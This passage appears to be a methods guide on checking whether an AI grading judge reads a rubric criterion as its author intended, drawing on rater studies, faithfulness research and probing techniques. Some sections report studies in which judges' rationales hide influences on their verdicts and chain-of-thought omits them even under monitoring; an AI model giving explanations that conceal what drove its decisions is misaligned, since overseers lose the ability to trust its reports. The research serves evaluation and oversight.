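The other response is one of the author's decided cases, "With a stiff neck and a fever, get to hospital straight away." The judge writes:

> The response has to make clear how soon the user should get emergency care. "Get to hospital straight away" leaves no doubt about the timing, so the criterion is met.

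| Coding question | Meningitis and rest | "Get to hospital straight away" |
|---|---|---|
| What does the judge take "when" to mean? | With which symptoms, as intended | How soon, which is a misreading |
| What does it take "emergency care" to mean? | Going to hospital, as intended | Going to hospital, as intended |
| Which words does it quote for the warning sign? | "a stiff neck with a fever" | None |
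| Which words does it quote for the instruction? | None, because the response has no such instruction | "Get to hospital straight away" |
| Does the verdict match the author's? | No | Yes |
| Code | Correct reading, misapplied | Misreading, hidden by a correct verdict |

Comparing verdicts would flag only the meningitis response, but the judge's rationale about timing in the other case is more useful to an author who wants to improve the wording. It suggests that the judge takes "when" to mean "how soon", in which case the judge would probably also credit "Call an ambulance now", which the author has decided earns nothing. The author could fix this by writing "with which symptoms" instead. In the meningitis case, the judge already reads the criterion correctly, so a clearer definition would probably not help, but requiring the judge to give a separate quotation for each required part might.

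Other rationales will point to the remaining two faults. If the judge's reading fits the criterion's words but conflicts with the intent statement, the wording is missing something. If the coder can't decide whether the reading is right even with the intent statement, the author still has to decide how the criterion applies to that case.

Two people should code the rationales separately, with the judge's verdict and the author's label hidden. Otherwise they may find a misreading in any rationale that leads to a wrong verdict. A model could code thousands of rationales, but its codes would need checking. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models rated whether rationales for court decisions were sufficient, and the better ones reached only "fair" agreement with a legal expert. The estimates were unreliable because they came from just 30 documents, but the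 models also often disagreed with one another about the same document.

### A precedent with human raters

The closest human precedent comes from a science test that asks pupils in US grades 4 to 6 to make a claim, for instance about whether a block of clay keeps its volume when rolled into a ball, and defend it. In an earlier study, pairs of raters had agreed poorly on how well the pupils argued. To find out why, Borowiec and Castle interviewed five of those raters for *Using Rater Cognition to Improve Generalizability of an Assessment of Scientific Argumentation* (2019). Each rater thought aloud over three responses they had already scored and answered questions such as "Why didn't you choose score Y?" None remembered their earlier decisions, so they were describing a new attempt at scoring, as a judge in a fresh session would.

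All five raters had trouble separating a good argument from a correct one, although the rubric stated that evidence and reasoning did not have to support a correct answer. One of them, Helen, would rarely give the top score to a pupil who had misunderstood the science. She knew the rule and set it aside, so clearer wording might not have changed her scores. The rubric also left unclear whether calculations were evidence or reasoning, so two raters counted them as reasoning and another counted numbers as evidence.

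Four raters treated words such as "because" as a sign of reasoning, though a pupil can write "because" and then just repeat an observation. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar error in judges that check a response's topic and not its claim. All five raters saw answers in which evidence and reasoning were mixed together or only implied, and one wanted to award 2.5 points. When unsure, all five relied heavily on the rubric's examples. One suspected that incorrect arguments were hard to score because the rubric had fewer examples of them.

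Borowiec and Castle made five changes to the rubric:

- Raters now gave evidence and reasoning separate scores.
- They scored scientific correctness first, so that they could then concentrate on the argument.
- Each question had clearer directions on what counted as evidence and what counted as reasoning, including that mathematical reasoning counts as reasoning.
- A note reminded raters to check whether words like "because" introduced any actual reasoning.
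- Comments beside the examples explained their scores.

Four new raters then scored responses by 84 pupils to four questions, using the original rubric and then the revised one.

| Measure | Original rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.619 | 0.664 |
| Dependability coefficient | 0.535 | 0.614 |
| Agreement among raters, item 1 | 0.312 | 0.459 |
| Agreement among raters, item 2A | 0.405 | 0.528 |
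| Agreement among raters, item 2B | 0.231 | 0.283 |
| Agreement among raters, item 3 | 0.602 | 0.555 |
| Scores that match the experts' | 64.73% | 64.29% |

The two coefficients estimate how far the scores reflect real differences among pupils. Let $\sigma^2_p$ be the variance due to those differences, $\sigma^2_\delta$ the error that affects how pupils rank, and $\sigma^2_\Delta$ the error that affects their actual scores, which also includes how strict the raters are and how hard the questions are. Then

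$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\delta}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

where $E\rho^2$ is the generalizability coefficient and $\Phi$ the dependability coefficient. For the original rubric, $E\rho^2$ is about 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.044), and for the revised one about 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.052). The error did not shrink. The coefficient rose because the revised rubric spread the pupils further apart.

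Agreement fell on item 3, and agreement on the new evidence score for item 2B was only 0.102. The raters also differed more in how they applied the revised rubric from one question to the next, a source of variation that rose from zero to 7.9% of the total.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether the raters understood the rubric as its authors intended, because the experts were its authors, Borowiec and Castle. After Borowiec and Castle put both rubrics on the same scale, the raters matched them no more often than before. Agreement on the separate evidence and reasoning scores was higher, at about 73%, but choosing between two scores is easier than choosing among three or four.

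All four raters used the original rubric first, on the same responses, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Borowiec and Castle chose this order because raters who saw the clearer definitions first could not have forgotten them. A judge model avoids this problem because it can score with each version in a separate session. The interviews found specific misunderstandings that low agreement alone could not identify, but there is much weaker evidence that correcting them brought raters closer to the authors' intention.

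### The same verdict for different reasons

In the rationale about timing, the judge reached the right verdict through a misreading. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often something like this happens in medicine. Three models judged whether chatbot answers to patients' questions left out important information, using rubrics that ranged from a three-point scale to a checklist. The researchers then compared the models' reasons with clinicians'.

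The judge and the clinician label both marked the answer as incomplete in 8,725 pairs. The judge and clinician cited the same core omission in 24.6% of these pairs, partly overlapping omissions in 45.2%, and entirely different ones in 30.2%. In one case, a pregnant user asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. If a developer used the judge's reasons to revise the answer, it would still lack the warning the clinician wanted.

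The comparison was lenient in one respect, because a judge that raised extra concerns still counted as agreeing if it covered the clinician's. The exact percentages are uncertain because DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, to sort the reasons, and they report no check of its accuracy beyond giving it some hand-labelled examples.

The clinician labels also came from two processes. For MedExpert, a set of 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, clinicians had listed the omissions in each answer and rated their severity. An answer counted as complete if it had no omissions or only mild ones. For HealthBench, GPT-4.1 applied criteria written by clinicians, and an answer counted as complete if it met at least 75% of them. Roughly four-fifths of the 8,725 pairs come from HealthBench, an estimate worked back from the published detection rates.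 In most pairs, then, one model compared a second model's reasons with how a third model had applied the clinicians' criteria.

The task was also much more open than applying one criterion. A medical answer can omit dozens of things, so two readers can agree that it is incomplete but name different gaps. The emergency-care criterion leaves less room for this. The judges were also poor at the task, so many of the shared verdicts were probably coincidences. Excluding one setting with circular labels, the chance that a judge scored a complete answer above an incomplete one was between 49% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

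DeLucia and colleagues' list of errors is easier to apply to other judges than their percentages. One category covers judges that accept a generic "consult your doctor" when the clinician expected specifics, such as what to watch for and how urgently to act. An author should expect this error on the headache rubric. In the largest category of missed omissions, the judge's explanation didn't mention the clinician's concern, so a tester reading only the explanation would find nothing wrong with it.

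A judge's reasons also seem to help predict training results in ways its verdicts don't. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured "spurious correctness", the share of a judge's correct decisions whose rationales don't match reference reasons. How well a judge's rationales matched strongly predicted how training on its rewards turned out, beyond what the accuracy of its verdicts predicted. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trains judges on their reasons as well. It multiplies a score for matching human reasons by a score for the correct verdict, so a judge needs both to earn a high reward. This might produce judges that understand criteria better, or judges that write approved reasons while their verdicts depend on something else. Coding the rationales would not distinguish the two.

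### Whether a rationale shows what drove the verdict

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the judge reached its verdict, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) reviews evidence that models' explanations of their own outputs become more plausible but somewhat less faithful. The usual test of faithfulness is to change something irrelevant, see whether the verdict changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the change.

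In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six judges that chose the better of two texts. They attached invented labels to the texts, such as "old" and "new", then swapped the labels and measured how much the judges' choices shifted.

| Judge, texts and labels | Shift in choices (percentage points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
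| Claude 3 Haiku, stories from 1950 or 2025 | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, factual answers from 1950 or 2025 | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers from 1950 or 2025 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers by a Black or white author | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B, factual answers by a Black or white author | 0 | 25% |

In their rationales, some judges never mentioned a label that strongly affected their choices, while others often mentioned one that had almost no effect. A coder who took these rationales at face value would have missed a large bias and reported one that barely existed. However, the output format put the choice before the reason, so the rationales were all retrospective, and the judges are now old models.

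Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether recording evidence first helps. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries, mostly two paraphrases by the same model. Two people checked a sample and called over 90% of those pairs ties. Without labels, Gemma 2 9B chose the first summary 540 times in 1,000. It chose the first all 1,000 times when that summary was labelled as written by a language model and the second as produced by an older method. When the labels were swapped, it still chose the first summary 800 times. Something in the labels therefore changed the verdicts while the texts stayed the same, but the labels did not simply pull the model towards one source.

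The explanations changed too, even when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations with and without labels, on a scale from 0 (identical text) to 1. These figures are hard to believe, because 0.5 already means the texts are unrelated, and both explanations discuss the same two summaries. The verdict counts are better evidence.

Their remedy has three steps. The judge first writes notes on each quality, with quotations from the texts, and may not give a verdict yet. It then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can no longer edit. The scores determine the ranking. With this procedure, Gemma called 937 of the 1,000 pairs ties without labels and 925 with them. An instruction to consider the same four qualities, without recording evidence first, worked much less well, with ties falling from 840 to 215 when labels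 were added. In the printed prompt for that version, however, the verdict still came before the explanation, so it was not a real test of reasoning first.

This is the best, though limited, support for asking a judge to quote its evidence before it decides. A label can change few verdicts when a judge calls nearly everything a tie, and the study gives no confidence intervals. The benefit could be smaller on a yes-or-no criterion, where the judge can't declare a tie.

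Newer work on reasoning models shows that reasoning written before the answer can also leave out influences on that answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions and information about the user's leanings, such as their politics. When an answer followed those leanings, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to follow them. In every model, the reasoning recorded this decision more often when the information stated the preference outright than when the model had to infer it from raw material such as emails. It also recorded the decision more often when the information was in the user's message than when a software tool returned it. This gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, and telling the models that someone would monitor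 their reasoning did not reliably close it.

These models were answering questions, not judging, but the difference between stated and inferred information is relevant to judges too. A criterion's words are in the prompt, so the judge's reading of "emergency care" has a fair chance of appearing in its reasoning. An assumption the judge has to infer, such as how strict a medical grader should be, is less likely to appear. If this is right, a think-aloud is better at revealing a misread word than an unstated assumption.

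An author can't look up how faithful a given judge is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, in different ways, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety framework reports. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says the existing tests are tied to particular tasks, so a good result on another task might not apply to rubric grading.

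### Using a rationale to predict other verdicts

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it helps predict what the model will do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had GPT-4.1 predict another model's answers to follow-up questions, with and without an explanation by GPT-3.5. On one set of questions, the explanation raised the share of correct predictions from 44.5% to 58.6%. Most of the gain came from GPT-4.1 guessing more often. When it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 73.3% to 76.8%.

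Rationales can therefore suggest how the judge reads a criterion, but they can't prove it. They are stronger evidence when they reveal a misreading than when they don't. If the judge takes "when" to mean "how soon" in 30 of 60 rationales, the author has good reason to suspect the word. But even if all 60 give the intended meaning, the judge may still be crediting any response that mentions a hospital, because it can easily paraphrase the criterion correctly without basing its verdict on that paraphrase.

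The author should test each suspected misreading with a prediction that could prove false. If the judge reads "when" as "how soon", it will credit "Call an ambulance now" and reject a response that names a warning sign and sends the user to hospital without mentioning urgency. The author can write both responses and have the judge score them. If the judge rejects the ambulance response because it names no warning sign, "how soon" was probably just loose wording in the rationale, and changing the criterion to fix it would be a mistake.

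## Having the judge restate the criterion in its own words

A judge's rationale for a score reflects how it read both the criterion and the response. To check only how the judge reads the criterion, a tester can ask it to restate the criterion in its own words before showing it any response. Interviewers use the same method to test survey questions. Willis (1999), in the manual *Cognitive Interviewing*, suggests asking, "Can you repeat the question I just asked in your own words?"

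A judge's restatement helps only if it replaces the words that could be misread. In one of Willis's examples, an interviewer asks how many times a person has talked to a doctor in the last 12 months. The person wonders whether to count a neighbour who is a doctor, a chiropractor, and visits to the children's paediatrician. Restating the question as "how often I've talked to a doctor in the past year" doesn't show which of these the person would count. *Cognitive Interviewing Practice* discusses the question "How strongly do you feel you belong to your immediate neighbourhood?", which some people find hard to answer because they take "belong to" to mean "be the property of". A restatement that keeps "belong to" wouldn't reveal this misreading, but "whether I feel part of the community" would show that the person understood the question as intended.

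Language models swap synonyms easily, so the risk of an empty paraphrase is greater with an AI judge. For example, a judge could restate the emergency-care criterion as "The answer informs the person at what point to obtain urgent treatment." This changes nearly every word but doesn't show whether the judge takes "when" to mean a time or a symptom.

### Getting restatements from a judge

The tester opens a fresh session and gives the judge the grading prompt's rules, the user's message about the headache and the criterion, but no response. The rules are needed because they can change what a criterion means, as the exception for "including" did in Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt. The instruction could be: "Write one or two sentences describing what a response must contain to meet this criterion. Do not use the words 'when', 'seek', 'emergency' or 'care'." Without "when", the judge has to choose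 between wording such as "with which symptoms" and "how soon". If it uses the equally ambiguous "at what point", the tester bans that phrase too and asks again.

The judge restates the criterion before seeing the response it will score, because a judge that has seen the response can interpret the criterion to fit it. Scoring happens in a separate session, since a restatement left in the conversation would influence the verdict.

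The tester needs several restatements because a single one can hide a second reading of the criterion. Suppose the tester samples ten at the settings used in training, and seven mention symptoms while three mention speed. The wording supports both readings, but the split doesn't predict how often the judge will use each one when it scores.

The tester then compares each restatement with the intent statement and lists what it adds, drops or changes. Here are three invented ones.

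| Restatement | Adds | Drops | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The answer must name at least one symptom that means the person should call an ambulance or go straight to hospital." | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| B. "The answer must make clear how quickly the person should get urgent medical help." | Nothing | The warning sign | "When" becomes "how soon", and emergency care becomes any urgent help |
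| C. "The answer must list the danger signs of a headache and advise the person to get medical attention if any appear." | A list of signs, though one is enough | The need to go immediately | Emergency care becomes any medical attention |

Restatement A mentions a symptom and the criterion doesn't, but A counts as a match because we compare it with the author's intention. B would make the judge too lenient. C is too strict about the number of signs and too lenient about where the user should go. Changes are stronger evidence of a misreading than drops, because any one-sentence summary leaves something out.

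A person should make this comparison, because models are poor at noticing what is missing. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot definitions that the researchers had falsified. Every model accepted 69 of the false definitions. Both reasoning models in the study accepted another 78 that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. One of these 78 described a standby element that takes over after a failure but omitted the phrase "in a primary element", so it no longer specified what had failed. The researchers suggest that models with broad background knowledge fill in the missing words themselves and so overlook the gap. A model checking restatement B might fill in the missing warning sign in the same way.

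### Scoring the same cases under the restatement

The tester can test a restatement by substituting it for the criterion. The judge scores the development cases under the author's wording and, in separate sessions, under the restatement. The scores help show whether the restatement changed the criterion's meaning, which a tester's rewording deliberately keeps the same. Each case has four possible results.

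| Verdict under the author's wording | Verdict under the restatement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the author's label | Matches | The judge's reading works for this case, or the case is too easy to reveal a difference |
| Wrong | Wrong | The judge is applying the reading it stated, and the author meant something else |
| Matches | Wrong | The restatement misdescribes how the judge scores, so it gives no reason to change the criterion |
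| Wrong | Matches | The judge can apply the right rule when the words spell it out, so the restatement is a candidate for the new wording |

These explanations need support from a pattern across several cases. A judge may overlook a warning sign buried in a long response under both wordings, and its two wrong verdicts then have nothing to do with how it read the criterion. Most cases also get the same verdict under every reading. For example, "With a stiff neck and a fever, get to hospital straight away" passes under all three restatements. Two of the author's other decided cases do separate the readings. "Call an ambulance now" passes only under B, and "A sudden, severe headache can mean a bleed. Seek urgent medical attention" passes under B and C but not A. If the judge, using the author's wording, rejects the ambulance response and credits the one about the bleed, its verdicts fit C, whatever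 it wrote when asked to restate the criterion.

The tester also needs to know the judge's repeat agreement, which is how often it gives the same verdict when given the same prompt twice. Suppose two runs with the author's wording agree on 94 cases in 100. If the verdicts under the restatement match those under the author's wording in 93 cases, the restatement works like the same criterion. If they match in only 70, the restatement poorly describes what the judge does, even if it matches the intent statement perfectly.

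### Correct definitions and wrong applications

The main objection to restatement is that a model can state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then, when asked, says that the word doesn't rhyme.

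Their argument begins with exams. A short exam can test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

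$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A person who answers the keystone questions about a concept correctly must understand it, and the keystone is often a request for a definition. This inference fails for language models if they can interpret the concept in ways no person would. A criterion's author who accepts a good restatement as proof that the judge understands it is assuming that the judge can't interpret it in such a way.

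To test the assumption, Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers had it classify examples, generate new ones under constraints, and edit existing ones so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

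| Task after a correct definition | Reported failure rate | Range across the seven models | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | About 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40% |

The classification figures are twice the error rate, so guessing scores 1. Classification is the task closest to judging, since the model has to decide whether an example is an instance of a concept. When the researchers credited a model with understanding only if it classified several examples correctly as well as defining the concept correctly, its performance on new examples improved only modestly. A good restatement followed by a few correct verdicts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a judge understands the criterion.

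A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, criticises the study for having no human baseline. Students also memorise definitions that they can't apply, so some of the gap may not be specific to models. The post also objects to the doubled scores, but it wrongly halves all three columns, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification figures. Another objection is to the material for psychological biases, 40 Reddit posts labelled by experts hired online. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and speculates that people would fail less often.

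The tasks raise two more doubts. Many of the generation prompts had demands unrelated to understanding the concept, such as a payoff matrix with no repeated numbers, so some failures may come from having to meet several constraints at once. Also, the classification question that the paper prints names the concept without defining it, so the model has to recall the definition, whereas a judge is given the text of the criterion.

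All seven models are now old, and nobody appears to have rerun the benchmark on models from 2026. Reasoning may help with part of the problem. In the original study, when models judged whether examples they had generated were valid, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini, a reasoning model, less than 2%. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on the researchers' automated test, in which models wrote and graded answers to related questions.

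*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) is the closest evidence on newer models, and it found the opposite gap. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether answers were acceptable with 93% to 96% accuracy, but they were worse at writing out the acceptable answers. On tasks with an algorithmic rule, GPT-5.1 was 26 percentage points worse and Opus 4.8 was 8 points worse. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1's score for writing out the answers rose from 67% to 98%, which almost closed the gap. This suggests that a judge's restatement may omit things the judge would credit correctly, and that testers should let it reason before it restates. However, the improvement came on tasks where the model could work through a rule step by step, and deciding whether a symptom is a good warning sign is not such a task.

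The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models' understanding in use as "real but uneven" and tied to the statistics of their training data. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. Reasoning models do much better, though probability still affects them. If judges behave similarly, the riskiest criteria give a common word an uncommon meaning, because the judge may restate the special meaning and then score by the usual one.

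The objection is strong enough that a tester should not count a correct restatement as a pass. It applies less to a wrong restatement, which gives the tester a specific error to look for in the verdicts.

### Inferring the rule from the verdicts

A tester can also ignore the judge's restatement and infer its rule from what it gives credit for. Economists similarly distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which appear in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models.

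For a single criterion, counting may be enough. Suppose 90 development responses send the user to emergency care, and two people mark whether each response names a warning sign and whether it uses urgent wording such as "now" or "straight away".

| Warning sign | Urgent wording | Author credits | Judge credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Yes | No | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
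| No | Yes | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| No | No | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

With urgent wording, the judge gives credit more often, by 67 percentage points when there is a warning sign and 75 when there isn't. A warning sign raises the rate by only 12 points with urgent wording and 20 without. The judge is therefore scoring by something close to restatement B. Even if all its restatements resembled A, the author should trust the verdicts over them, because the verdicts determine the reward. Real responses are rarely spread so evenly across the four combinations. If nearly every response with a warning sign also has urgent wording, counting verdicts can't separate the effects of the two.

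Counting also requires the tester to guess the relevant features in advance. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) introduced a way to have a model propose them. It starts from pairs of responses and a record of which one people preferred, and looks for a short list of written principles, or constitution, from which a model can reproduce those choices:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c:\ |c| \le n} \ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)$$

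Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices, $p_M(c)$ for the choices that model $M$ makes when it follows constitution $c$, and $n$ for the maximum number of principles. A model proposes principles that would explain the original choices. The procedure then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests those, and discards any that predict the choices badly. To study a judge, a tester would replace the human choices with the judge's verdicts. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) points out that the procedure's later steps filter principles without rewriting them, so a bad principle can displace better alternatives.

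*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach with six models and three sets of human preferences. A model following the inferred principles reproduced 64.5% of new choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewriting weak principles using counterexamples raised this by only about one point. Models also interpreted the principles differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they chose the same response about 72% of the time, while repeated runs of a single model agreed 80.5% of the time. A model following a vague principle can also fill the gaps with its own preferences, which makes the principle seem to explain more than it does. For a single criterion, it would be safer for a person to apply the inferred rule to new responses and compare the results with the judge's verdicts.

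In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from two judges that label prompts as harmful or harmless. For each verdict, one model proposes concepts for and against it, a statistical method finds the words that influenced the judge, and another model keeps only the concepts that those words support. One judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. The explanation was that it did so because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context". The criterion's author can use the "despite" part directly, because it names the exception that the criterion should have made.

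The method then merges these explanations into general rules. Across seven datasets, the rules matched one judge's verdicts 71% to 98% of the time and the other's 57% to 97%. Some of the highest figures come from datasets of harmful prompts, where a rule that called everything harmful would also do well. On XSTest, which mixes dangerous prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous, the figures were 74% and 60%. Eighteen of the researchers' colleagues tried to predict a judge's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. Those who had the new rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had rules from an older method.

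The tester should also infer a rule from the author's labels, because labels can depart from the written intention. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* describes a criterion for whether a chatbot's reply is understandable. Under the written criterion, raters were supposed to disregard whether the reply was "on topic or otherwise well-formed", but they failed replies that contradicted themselves. Jev, which followed the text, passed 90.3% of replies, while the raters passed 68.1%. If the author's labels depart from the criterion in a similar way, a judge that has read it correctly will appear to have misread it.

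### Whether a judge can report what it weighs

Some criteria require the judge to balance several qualities, such as "The explanation is clear, accurate and suitably detailed". A restatement of that criterion could name all three and still not reveal which one the judge favours when they conflict. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, estimated such weights from verdicts. They had 21 judges choose between responses in 50,013 pairs and, separately, compare the responses on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. For each judge $j$, they then fitted

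$$\Pr(\text{judge } j \text{ prefers response } A) \approx \sigma(b_j + \mathbf{w}_j^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{d}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{d}_j$ records how the judge compared the two responses on each attribute, $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the weights, $b_j$ is a constant and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The weights were stable within each judge, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986 when the researchers estimated them from separate halves of the data. Between judges, they correlated at only 0.609 on average. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Yet when judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons (leaving out two judges whose comparisons depended heavily on the order of the responses). Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from priorities, though agreement on factual accuracy was much lower, at 64.2%.

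Written criteria did not reliably correct the weights that judges gave to different attributes. Cao and colleagues gave each judge a rubric of the six attributes that best predicted a set of reference labels. With the rubric, Qwen3.5-4B's agreement with the labels rose, but its weights moved further from those the labels implied. Better agreement therefore doesn't show that a judge has adopted the priorities of the criterion's author.

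Asking the judge how much weight it gives each consideration would be simpler, but it may not be able to answer accurately. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) found that models could state only a small fraction of the simple rules they used to classify text, such as "The input repeats the word 'existent'". The researchers chose rules hard enough to show the models' limits, so that fraction doesn't indicate how often judges fail.

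In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) got better results by first giving models preferences they could not guess. The researchers invented 100 characters, each making one type of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between flats, and assigned random weights to five attributes per choice. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights. In new sessions, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the models' actual choices.

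| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the trained preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training to report weights accurately | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences that nobody had trained, before the reporting training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences that nobody had trained, after it | 0.71 | 0.70 |

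Common sense can't explain the reports, because the trained weights were random. But the models may not be introspecting. Plunkett and colleagues note that training on the choices could also have taught the models to describe themselves accordingly. The best comparable figure for people is about 0.80. The fourth row is the most relevant to an author with an ordinary judge. Its correlation of 0.46 means that the reports account for about a fifth of the variation in the weights, and common sense may explain some of that, since nobody had randomised the preferences in that row.

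Newer, broader tests are less encouraging. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their measured behaviour on traits such as sycophancy and reward hacking. The average correlation was 0.04. The average of other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour slightly better, at 0.10. When given a record of its past behaviour, a model predicted itself with a correlation of 0.19, while an outside analyst with the same record reached 0.28. General questions about traits may be harder to answer than questions about how much each factor counts in one kind of choice, which could explain part of the difference from Plunkett and colleagues' results.

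A mismatch between reported and inferred weights also doesn't prove that the judge lacks self-knowledge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which studies the same mismatch in people who rate AI responses, lists context as another possible explanation. Someone may weigh detail heavily for one request and hardly at all for another. A judge could apply "suitably detailed" in the same way, and a single set of weights would then misdescribe how it judges.

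The comparison with other models' self-descriptions suggests a simple control for restatements too. The tester has a second model restate the emergency-care criterion, then checks whether its restatements predict the judge's verdicts as well as the judge's own do. If they do, the judge's restatements are competent readings of the criterion's wording but contain no special information about how this judge scores.

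## Probing the judge with questions and constructed cases

A restatement is only a sentence or two long, so it rarely settles the cases an author worries about. A judge might correctly paraphrase the emergency-care criterion as "name a symptom that means the person should go to hospital" but still accept "seek urgent medical attention". The tester can ask the judge about that phrase, which interviewers call probing, or write a response that includes it and have the judge score it. Questions can reveal misreadings that nobody expected, but scored cases are better evidence of how the judge will score responses during training.

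### Five kinds of probe

In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025) gave 64 people a survey in which a GPT-4o chatbot followed up their answers with one of four kinds of probe. Descriptive probes asked for the details of an event, idiographic probes for one particular example, clarifying probes for what the person meant by something they had said, and explanatory probes for the reasons behind it. An AI judge can define a term, give reasons and invent examples, though it has no events to recall. For the emergency-care criterion, five kinds of probe cover most of what the author needs to know.

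| What the probe asks about | Neutral version | Leading version |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a term | "What does 'emergency care' mean in this criterion?" | "'Emergency care' includes seeing a GP, doesn't it?" |
| Limits | "What is the least a response could say and still meet this criterion?" | "Does the response have to name a warning sign?" |
| Confidence | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that the criterion's author would give the same verdict?" | "Are you confident that this verdict is right?" |
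| Hypothetical case | "A response says only 'Call an ambulance now.' Is the criterion met or not met?" | "'Call an ambulance now' doesn't tell the user when to go, does it?" |
| Reason for not giving the other score | "What is the smallest change to the response that would reverse your verdict?" | "Shouldn't this have failed, since it names no symptom?" |

A neutral probe leaves the answer open. A leading probe supplies an answer and invites the judge to agree, which spoils the test even when that answer is correct. For example, the judge may agree that a response must name a warning sign even though it never checked for one before the tester mentioned it.

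Asking the judge a neutral question about the criterion's limits often produces a ready-made test case. If the judge replies that "If it gets any worse, go to A&E" would be just enough, the author can see that the judge accepts a vaguer sign than intended. Confidence ratings are harder to use because they help only if the judge is wrong less often when it reports high confidence, which the tester has to check against the author's labels. The judge can answer a hypothetical case quickly, but it does so outside the grading prompt and may decide differently when it scores the same words under the prompt's rules.

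Borowiec and Castle asked their human raters why they hadn't chosen another score, but asking for a reason can prompt an invented one. If the tester instead asks the judge for the smallest change that would reverse its verdict, they can check the answer by making that change and having the judge score the result.

### Leading probes and the tendency to agree

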